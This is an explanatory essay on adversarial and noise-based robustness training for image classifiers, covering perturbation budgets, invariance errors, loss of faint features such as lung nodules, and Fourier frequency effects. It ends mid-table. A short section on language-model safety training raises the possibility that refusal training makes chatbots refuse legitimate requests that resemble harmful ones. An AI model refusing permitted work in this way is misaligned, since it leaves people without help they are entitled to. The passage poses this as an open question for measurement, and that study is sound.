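# What robustness training makes models ignore, and why it matters for AI safety

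## Robustness objectives and what it means for a model to ignore something

Robustness training is a family of methods for making a machine-learning model keep its answer the same when its input changes in ways that should not matter. The change may be malicious, as when an attacker alters a few pixels to get a picture past a filter, or accidental, like the grain from a cheap camera. Researchers developed these methods mainly on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, where they work up to a point. But a model that becomes harder to tamper with can also become worse at detecting something small that matters. In *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*, Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019) trained a chest X-ray classifier this way. It became more accurate at locating enlarged hearts and pneumonia but less accurate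 at locating nodules, which are small round spots in the lung.

Developers of language models have a related worry that training chatbots to stay harmless however someone words a request may also make them unresponsive to wording that should change the answer. Whether the chatbot and image cases are more than superficially similar depends on what each kind of training requires of a model. For images, that requirement has an exact mathematical form.

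### Training against the worst case

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. It combines them with its weights, often many millions of adjustable numbers, to produce a probability for each label. To train it, engineers run labelled examples through the model and compute a loss for each one, which is large when the model gave the true label a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows how to adjust each weight slightly so that the loss falls. After many rounds of adjustment, the average loss is low. The model can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that helps lower the loss, whether or not a person would recognise the pattern as a clue.

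An attacker can use the same calculus to raise the loss, by holding the weights fixed, taking the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changing the image accordingly. The result is an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the model gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such slight changes are enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If each input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the total can change a lot even though no input moves by more than ε.

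The usual defence is adversarial training, which puts such altered images into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its true label, L for the loss and δ for a change to the image. The inner part of the formula finds, for each image, the change within the perturbation budget ε that raises the loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average. If that average gets close to zero, no change within the budget can mislead the model, including changes found by future attacks. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

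Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it. The faster method takes a single gradient step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent is more accurate. It repeatedly takes a small step and moves the image back inside the budget if it has left. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept arriving at very similar losses, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that it gets near the worst case. When they trained networks with single steps and a large budget, the networks adapted to the narrow set of images that one step produces and had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

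On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered images (clean accuracy), against 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. It scored 45.8% when an attacker could alter every image within the budget (robust accuracy). Results have improved since. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four recent models, the best of which reaches 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 4 on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

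Robust models still lose clean accuracy, and papers on them seldom report the loss. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of matching design and found that the robust ones scored 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons used a related design rather than the same one, and with exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points.

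### What counts as a small change

The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε means nothing until someone says how to measure the size of a change. Two measures dominate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change at any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is a total over all pixels: square each change, add the squares, take the square root. Take an image of four pixels:

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
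| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |

The single bright dot and the faint haze have the same ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ∞ budget of 2 allows the haze and not the dot. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, in photographs with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel from black to white, 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

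### Random noise as a second objective

A simpler robustness objective, random-noise augmentation, uses no attacker. Engineers add random noise to the training images and leave the labels unchanged. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) drew a random noise level between zero and a maximum for each image, then added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of that strength. The model has to do well on average over the changes rather than against the worst of them.

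Training on random noise demands much less of a model than adversarial training does. Random noise opposes the sign of a given weight about as often as it matches it, so most of the effect cancels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack produced an error rate of 89.4% on an undefended network. Two versions of noise training left the rate at 86.2% and 90.4%, while adversarial training cut it to 17.9%. Ford and colleagues later found more overlap on CIFAR-10, where each kind of training improved both kinds of robustness, but mostly the kind it targeted.

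Noise can even guarantee robustness to small changes. Cohen and colleagues classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer. With two classes, that answer provably cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level, p is the share of copies given that answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If 84% of the copies agree, the safe distance is about σ. For a given p, more noise increases this distance, but clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 67% to 57% to 44% as they raised σ from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0.

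### Insensitivity to what?

Both objectives penalise a model for changing its answer, so they train it to be insensitive to certain changes in the input. The designer chooses those changes by picking the norm and ε, or the type and strength of the noise. The simplest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to give every input the same answer. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they adversarially trained networks that were too small for the task. The networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could have made them accurate classifiers.

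The original argument for requiring models to ignore small changes was modest. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image already discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to differences below that. Current perturbation budgets are several times larger, and on MNIST researchers routinely allow 0.3 or 0.4 of the entire range. Budgets that large assume that no permitted change alters what the picture shows, which can be false.

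Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a provably robust model can be wrong when a change within the budget alters the true label. They edited 50 MNIST digits by hand, within a budget of 0.4, so that people would read a different digit. They then tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change within that budget. It agreed with the human readers on 12% of the edited images. The proof was sound, but the model kept its original answers after the edits had made them wrong. MNIST is an extreme case because it is the only vision task on which anyone has achieved robustness to such large changes, but the same logic applies wherever the budget exceeds the smallest change that alters the true label.

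Insensitivity can also discard useful information, even when every label stays correct. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to the input. Adversarial training steers a classifier away from features that are useful but not robust. To test whether those features carry information, the researchers altered images slightly so that an ordinary model would assign them to another class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new model on the result. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. The new model still did well on normal test images, so the imperceptible patterns were real evidence about the label.

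Better optimisation or more data would not always fix this. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which three classes lie along a line as overlapping bell curves, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the cases. Any case within ε of a boundary between two answers counts as an error, because a permitted change can move it across. A classifier that never gives the middle answer has one boundary instead of two. In this example, its robust error is lower than that of a classifier that uses all three answers, even though it gets the 30% of cases in the middle class wrong.

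A norm also doesn't reproduce the human sense of which pictures are alike. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images built to set it against another model, each model predicted individual choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, which is about chance, while the majority view of other participants predicted them 85.0–86.8% of the time. Those images were picked to be hard for the models, so a fairer estimate of the gap comes from 17 robust models that played no part in making them. On the same images, these models matched people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

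### Erased, unused, withheld

A model ignores a feature if it gives the same answer with and without it, but quite different internal mechanisms could produce this result.

A feature that a model ignores may be erased, meaning that the model no longer represents it and it cannot be recovered by studying the model. It may be unused, meaning that the model represents it but does not rely on it, like a doctor who reads a patient's weight on the chart but prescribes the standard dose. Or it may be withheld, meaning that the model relies on it internally but does not express it, like a clinic receptionist who plans the day around a patient's appointment but does not tell a caller about it.

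Each case needs a different repair. Restoring erased information requires retraining the model's deeper layers with an objective that rewards keeping it. If the information is present but unused, changing the last step may be enough. If the model withholds the information, the repair is to change what the model expresses or find a way to read its internal state directly.

The clearest example of a feature that a network has learned but doesn't use comes from ordinary training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. The bird is the core feature, which determines the label, and the background is a spurious feature, which only correlates with it. When the two conflicted,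 accuracy on the worst-affected group was 38.4%, but it was 94% when the background was replaced with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds but was relying on the background. Retraining only the final layer, on a small set of images where bird and background were unrelated, fixed most of such failures. But when the spurious feature was very simple and always matched the label in training, and the core feature was complex, the core feature could no longer be fully recovered from the network's internal activity, which is closer to erasure.

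Evidence conflicts on whether adversarially trained models discard the information they ignore. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, froze all but the last layer of such models and retrained that layer on clean images. Clean accuracy rose, but robustness fell by more. The deeper layers had therefore kept useful information that the robust classifier ignored, and using it removed much of the robustness. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), however, robustness survived retraining of the last layers and even rose slightly, which suggests that the deeper features themselves had changed. A theoretical analysis, *Feature Purification* (2020), reaches an intermediate conclusion, that adversarial training removes no existing feature but alters a small part of each. These results don't justify assuming that the information a robust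 model ignores is gone, or that it can be recovered without losing robustness.

A language model can withhold much more information than an image classifier, whose only output is a label. It can represent a fact and use it to form a reply without ever stating it.

### Safety training

Safety training comes after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It usually begins with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample requests, written by people or another model. Preference training follows, in which raters compare two responses to the same request and the model learns to favour the kind they choose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. All of these stages train the model to refuse harmful requests. The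 supervised examples include polite refusals, and raters and scoring systems mark down responses that comply.

Little of this is adversarial training in the formal sense. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical statement of a language model's robustness must specify the possible inputs and outputs, the allowed attacks, and the goals and consequences of an attack. Safety training usually lacks several of these. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that attacks on language models have no meaningful bound, since any text might draw out a harmful reply, and that no formal loss function captures "harmful". The goal also differs, because an image classifier should give an altered picture the same answer it gave the original, whereas a chatbot should never produce certain content, whatever the input.

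Some developers train on attacks that have worked before, or perturb a model's internal activity during training, which is closer to the min-max approach. For models trained in other ways, a result about ℓ∞ budgets is not evidence by itself. The looser parallel is that training a model to refuse a harmful request across many wordings also rewards insensitivity to wording, and sometimes only a few words distinguish a pharmacist's question from a poisoner's. Only measurements on language models can show whether they lose that distinction and so refuse legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

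## How a perturbation budget removes small and faint features

A perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. For simple image models, a short calculation gives the budget's exact effect. Once the budget reaches half the difference that a feature makes to the image, no classifier can use that feature reliably under attack. Features that cover few pixels or barely stand out from their surroundings make the smallest differences, so a budget can remove them while leaving large, bold features mostly intact.

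### Two overlapping classes

Suppose pictures come in two equally common classes, such as "spot" and "no spot". The pictures in each class vary around an average picture, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The two averages lie at +μ and −μ, measured from their midpoint, so ‖μ‖ is half the distance between them.

The best ordinary classifier picks the class whose average is closer to the picture. Only the picture's position along the line through the two averages matters. Measured from the midpoint between them, a "spot" picture lies at ‖μ‖ plus random noise, and the classifier gets it right if that sum is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(‖μ‖), where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations.

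An attacker with an ℓ2 budget does the most damage by moving each picture straight towards the other average, which lowers ‖μ‖ to ‖μ‖ − ε. Dobriban and colleagues proved that the best robust classifier is simply the best ordinary classifier for two classes whose averages have moved closer together:

effective average = μ × (1 − ε/‖μ‖)

best robust accuracy = Φ(‖μ‖ − ε)

With ‖μ‖ = 2, clean accuracy is 97.7%. A budget of 1 lowers the best robust accuracy to 84.1%, and a budget of 2 lowers it to 50%, which is chance. No deep network can exceed these figures, however much data it trains on.

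When ε reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can shift the two classes until they coincide. Beyond that point, the classifier that picks the closer average is right less than half the time under attack, while one that gives every picture the same answer is still right half the time. The training objective therefore favours a model that ignores the spot.

The formula shrinks every part of μ in the same proportion, so it does not make a classifier drop one feature and keep another. If the classes are equally common, the best rule stays the same until ε reaches ‖μ‖, and only its robust accuracy falls. If one class is rarer, the boundary also shifts so that the rule predicts that class less often. An ℓ2 budget removes a small feature when a label depends on that feature alone, as when a chest X-ray classifier gives a separate answer for nodules.

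### Weak features under an ℓ∞ budget

An ℓ∞ budget does separate weak clues from strong ones. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. On average, pixel j moves the total towards the right answer by |w_j| × |μ_j|, provided its weight has the right sign. The attacker can move every pixel at once, and by shifting this one by ε pushes the total back by |w_j| × ε. The pixel's net contribution is

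|w_j| × (|μ_j| − ε)

If a pixel's strength |μ_j| is below the perturbation budget ε, any weight on it does more harm than good. Dobriban and colleagues showed that the best linear classifier subtracts ε from the strength of every pixel and gives zero weight to any pixel whose strength is ε or less. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. If three pixels have strengths of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1, an ordinary classifier weights them in those proportions. With ε = 0.2, the weights become 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so a more complex model might do better.

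Giving faint pixels zero weight can discard most of the evidence, even though each pixel holds little. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label is +1 or −1, and the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve whose average lies a small distance η from zero, on the side of the label. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one alone gives the right answer about 51% of the time. Their average is right more than 99% of the time, because averaging cancels out the noise.

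An attacker with a budget of 0.03 can cancel the weak features, and one with a budget of 0.06 can make them all point to the wrong class. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, hardly moves. Suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. In clean data, this happens when the strong feature is wrong, so a classifier must follow the weak ones to exceed 95% accuracy. In attacked data, it usually happens when the strong feature is right. The classifier receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot classify both correctly. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

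For a standard type of linear classifier, adversarial training provably gives every weak feature a weight of exactly zero, so the classifier relies only on the strong feature. Its accuracy is then 95% with or without an attack. It has lost more than four points of clean accuracy, even though every weak feature was real evidence and the proof assumes unlimited data.

The same kind of threshold appears with real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary one gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. The one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a cutoff that depended on ε. On the training images, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.1% and robust accuracy rose from about 14% to 76%. (The paper's test figures for the robust classifier cannot be right as printed, because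 they put its accuracy higher under attack than without one.)

An ordinary classifier trained on only the most strongly correlated pixels, with no attacker involved, was more robust than the adversarially trained one when the number of pixels was small enough. Discarding weak pixels is therefore enough to make this simple model robust, which suggests that adversarial training protects the classifier by removing weak evidence, rather than removing it by accident.

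Some of that weak evidence is worthless. In a small training set, a pixel can correlate with the label by chance, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. An ordinary classifier learns these chance correlations along with the real ones. When Tsipras and colleagues had few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. The gain shrank as they added images and eventually became a loss. A threshold lowers accuracy most when there is enough data to tell real faint clues from chance ones.

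Deep networks have no comparable formula, but their clean accuracy falls as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, one network scored 92.2% after ordinary training and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after robustness training with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. At the largest budget, training on half clean and half attacked images recovered about five points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. These figures are consistent with larger budgets raising the strength a feature needs to remain useful, but they do not identify which features the network stopped using.

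### A nodule and a heart border

We can apply the two-class model to a chest X-ray. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, and let a feature cover k pixels, each brighter than its surroundings by a contrast c. Adding the feature changes k pixels by c each, so the change has an ℓ2 size of c√k. In the notation above, ‖μ‖ is half of this, because the attacker can move both "present" and "absent" images and needs to move each only halfway towards the other.

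The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real X-rays. The nodule is a disc about 10 pixels across.

| | Nodule | Heart border |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, k | 79 | 2,000 |
| Contrast, c | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 size, c√k | 0.89 | 4.47 |
| Half of the ℓ2 size | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| Signal left with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | none | 78% |
| Signal left with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 | 40% | 40% |
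| Signal left with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 | none | none |

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change each of the nodule's 79 pixels by 0.056. If the nodule is present, the attacker can reduce its contrast from 0.1 to 0.044. If it is absent, the attacker can add a false spot with a contrast of 0.056. The healthy lung then shows a brighter spot than the diseased one, so a classifier that detects nodules by their brightness gets both images wrong. The same budget spread over the heart border changes each pixel by only 0.011, so a real border keeps a contrast of 0.089 and is easy to tell apart from a false one, which reaches only 0.011.

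A budget of 0.5 is not extreme. Tsipras and colleagues used ℓ2 budgets of about 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on a subset of ImageNet.

A feature of k pixels with contrast c keeps some signal under an ℓ2 budget of ε if k is greater than (2ε/c)². With ε = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 100 pixels, a disc about 11 pixels across. Halving the contrast raises the threshold to 400 pixels. Scaling an X-ray down from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side leaves a nodule with about a twentieth of its pixels, so a budget too small to remove the nodule at full resolution may remove it from the smaller image.

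Under an ℓ∞ budget, the cutoff is c/2 whatever the size of the feature. A budget of 0.03, close to the 8/255 that researchers often use for photographs, takes the same share of the signal from the nodule as from the heart border. In practice, the classifier still loses more accuracy on the nodule because the nodule provides less evidence to begin with. Suppose every pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an attack, the classifier almost never misjudges either feature. With the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, its best accuracy is about 96% for the nodule and almost 100% for the heart border.

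The calculation assumes that the classifier knows exactly where a nodule would be and what the lung looks like without one. A real classifier has to search the whole lung, where ribs and blood vessels can resemble nodules, though it may also find other signs of disease nearby. The result is consistent with the lower accuracy on nodules that Khakzar and colleagues found after adversarial training, but it cannot predict the size of the loss.

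### When the budget can change the true label

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.89, the attacker in this example can remove the nodule completely. Adversarial training would still require the answer "nodule", which is now wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues call a case of this error an invariance example. A change within the budget gives the image a different true label, as people judge it, but the model's answer stays the same. Standard robustness tests check only for the usual error, a sensitivity example, in which a change within the budget alters the model's answer but not the true label.

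Tramèr and colleagues argue that adjusting the budget cannot prevent both errors, because the usual norms do not match human judgement. A norm would match only if every picture were closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different label. In a counterexample from ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

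Suppose a picture shows a goldfinch, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. If the budget is no larger than ε*, some pictures that still show a goldfinch lie outside it, and the model may get them wrong. If the budget is larger than ε*, it includes a picture of something else, which a model that keeps its answer for every permitted change must get wrong. A better measure of distance could reduce the problem, but a perfect one would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label any picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

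To test whether robust models make such errors, they wrote a program that altered MNIST digits. For each digit, it searched the training set for a digit of another class that could be shifted or rotated to resemble it closely, then changed the original to look more like that digit, within a fixed budget. One researcher also made 50 edits by hand. Forty people then each classified 100 images, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of the digits and the hand edits on 88%. With a budget of 0.3, the rates fell to 21% and 26%.

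The table shows how often several models agreed with people. Every row except the first covers only images that the program altered successfully. The "black-and-white" model is a defence that turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the image.

| Images | Ordinary network | Trained with ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | Trained with ℓ2 budget of 2 | Black-and-white model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
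| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% | 8% |
| Any change to about 26 pixels | 80% | 56% | 27% | 47% |

Every robust model did worse than the ordinary network on every kind of altered image. Some of the comparisons test models on larger or different changes than they trained on. The fairest comparison is between the ordinary network and the network trained at 0.3, both tested on changes of 0.3. Judging from the success rates, it used about 21 images. The ordinary network's answers matched people's judgments on about seven of them, and the robust network's matched on none. The gap is large for so few images, and it recurs in the other comparisons. But the ordinary network's score of 33% is also poor, so adversarial training made an existing weakness worse.

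A further experiment supports the claim that training caused the difference. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than the ordinary one did. A network trained at 0.2 was also more likely than the ordinary one to miss changes of 0.3 and above that altered the correct label, even though training scarcely protects against sensitivity attacks larger than the budget.

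The provably robust model agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits but on 63% of the program's 100 alterations (60% in the paper's introduction), which used the same budget of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's alterations, and its score was higher on these mainly because most of them had not changed what people saw. One person made the hand edits specifically to change the label, so they do not show how often such images would occur by chance.

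### Why test accuracy does not reveal the loss

All of these models scored 99% on unaltered digits, despite ignoring changes that turn one digit into another. They could score this well because MNIST contains few images that would expose this flaw. Its digits are centred, upright and almost entirely black and white, so digits of different classes are far apart.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple geometric example. Points lie on two spheres in 500-dimensional space, which share a centre and have radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, but it measures the distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost always right on random points, because the missing coordinates contribute on average only 2% of the squared distance. But moving a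 point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ten missing coordinates doesn't change the classifier's answer.

The same paper explains why a model that first turns every pixel fully black or white is vulnerable. This step makes a classifier very robust to ℓ∞ changes, since most of them do not push a pixel across the halfway point. But it can also make an image that people read as a 4 identical to one that they read as a 1, so the network never receives the information that distinguishes them.

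Tramèr and colleagues also show how robustness training can replace the right feature with the wrong one. In their model, a core feature of +0.5 or −0.5 always determines the true label. A spurious feature of +1 or −1 has almost no relation to the label in general, but the training set is a curated sample in which this feature and the label nearly always agree. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can reverse the core feature but not the spurious one, so a classifier that uses only the spurious feature has very high robust accuracy on the training set and on test data collected in the same way. Robustness training therefore favours the feature with the larger values, whether or not it determines the label. They suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature for the digit 8 in MNIST.

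A designer who knows that a feature is irrelevant can partly remedy the problem by varying that feature at random during training, so that it no longer predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by slightly rotating and shifting the digits as well as adding the attacker's changes. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

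Ordinary training can also leave a network insensitive to things that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position indicated the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images, but when the researchers removed the pixel, it got 73.8% of the digits wrong. They blame the standard loss, which stops rewarding a network for learning more about an image once it can predict the label from one clue.

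In this case the network still contained the neglected information. The researchers also used networks that can run backwards to reproduce the original image exactly, so no information about the image is lost. The network's answer depends on only a few of its final numbers. For the standard version trained on digits, a second classifier could predict the label from the remaining numbers more accurately than the network itself did. The researchers then changed the loss to penalise the network for leaving label information in the remaining numbers. In the single-pixel test, this cut the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% with the same network design.

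A perturbation budget can also remove misleading clues of this kind. One fully bright pixel on a black background has an ℓ2 size of 1. By the formula for the nodule, an ℓ2 budget of half that size, 0.5, would make the pixel useless as a clue, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 would leave it usable. Whether robustness training helps or harms therefore depends on which features in the dataset are small or faint, and the designer may not know that in advance.

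### Evidence from photographs

The experiments in which people relabelled digits used small, nearly black-and-white images. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in any set of photographs that contains small objects, because a small ℓ2 change can cover one. They also cite work that used ℓ∞ changes above the usual budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. In one case, a patterned change of 16 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and in another, changes of 25 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10.

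A later study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), found that even the usual budget can alter what people see. The team trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 74% robust accuracy at a budget of 8, a record at the time, and then showed people images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of all attacked images, so people would score only about 90% on the benchmark. They also extrapolated from networks of different sizes and training sets, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% too.

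The result confirms that, for small photographs, the budget can exceed the true distance between classes. Adversarial training therefore sometimes penalises a network for changing its answer when the correct answer has changed too. The result does not show that the network ignores such changes, because people saw only images on which its answer had changed. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite an experiment on larger photographs, in which changes designed to fool a robust network misled people more easily than changes designed to fool an ordinary one. This is some evidence that robust networks rely on features closer to the ones people use.

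Other results suggest that robust training makes networks more selective about images unlike any photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They estimated the number of independent directions in which such images vary. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a given class varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20, depending on the method. The ordinary network therefore confidently labeled an enormous range of images that look like noise to people.

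Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with higher robust accuracy accepted images that varied in fewer directions, though even the best were far from the number of directions in which photographs vary. That number only roughly approximates human perception, because people also recognise cats in drawings and in pictures unlike any in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues point to a related finding about the numbers a network computes just before its answer. Two images that people label differently but that produce almost the same numbers are easy to find for ordinary networks and hard to find for robust ones.

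These findings are compatible with the results on digits because Salvatore and colleagues searched the whole space of possible images, while Tramèr and colleagues altered real images within a fixed budget. Compared with an ordinary network, a robust one can be less likely to classify noise as a cat but also less likely to detect a small change to a real image, such as a nodule added to a healthy X-ray.

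## The loss of fine detail in images

Fine detail usually changes an image very little, which puts it within reach of a small perturbation budget. Fourier analysis makes this measurable. It splits an image into waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes of the form

A × cos(2π(um + vn)/N + φ)

Here m and n give a pixel's position in an image N pixels wide and high. A is the wave's strength, u and v are its numbers of cycles across and down the image, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Adding up all the waves reproduces the image exactly. Waves with few cycles (low frequencies) represent slow variation, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Waves with many cycles (high frequencies) represent changes over a few pixels, such as edges, texture and the outlines of small spots.

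Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same surface and have similar brightness, so the high frequencies are weak. On average, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. A wave with four times the frequency has about a quarter of the strength and, because energy is strength squared, about a sixteenth of the energy.

Suppose the sky in a picture has a brightness of 0.8 and the ground 0.4, while an animal's fur alternates between 0.62 and 0.58 from one pixel to the next. An attacker has to change every pixel by 0.2 to make the sky and ground equally bright, but only by 0.02 to erase the stripes in the fur. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the attacker can therefore erase the stripes but not the contrast between sky and ground.

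An ℓ2 budget works similarly, because the squared ℓ2 size of a change is the sum of the squared sizes of its waves. Two classes cannot differ by much at frequencies where all images have little energy, so a small budget can cancel the difference. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that the boundary between classes tends to be farthest away along low-frequency directions, so a model that mainly uses those should be more robust. Random Gaussian noise also affects fine detail, because it is equally strong at every frequency and so drowns out the weakest waves first.

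### The Fourier heat map

Weak waves can still hold a lot of information. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs after removing either the low or the high frequencies. When the images kept only high frequencies, people could barely make anything out until the researchers rescaled them, but a classifier got more than 50% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%.

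The researchers then compared three CIFAR-10 networks: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one and one trained on images with random noise. They made a Fourier heat map for each:

1. Choose a frequency and make a pattern that consists of a single wave at that frequency, with an ℓ2 size of 4.
2. Add the pattern to 1,000 test images or subtract it, choosing at random for each colour channel.
3. Record the network's error rate on these images.
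4. Repeat for every frequency and plot the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Both robust networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but slightly more at the very lowest ones. A second test used random noise confined to a band of frequencies. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either robust network when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but the robust networks did much better when it contained only high ones.

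Adversarial training also shifted the image changes that fooled the network from an even spread across frequencies to mostly low frequencies. Small high-frequency changes no longer had much effect on the network's answer, so attacks had to alter coarser features.

### Contrast and fog

This shift towards low frequencies can make networks less accurate when the weather or the lighting changes. Ford and colleagues found that, under the most severe reduction in contrast in a standard test set, accuracy was 85.66% for an ordinary network and 55.29% for an adversarially trained one. Yin and colleagues proposed that robust networks do worse here because they rely more on low frequencies, which are mostly what fog and reduced contrast alter. In their explanation, noise and blur mostly alter the high frequencies that robust networks use less.

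The table gives the accuracy of their own three networks, averaged over five levels of severity for each type of damage.

| Images | Ordinary | Trained on random noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
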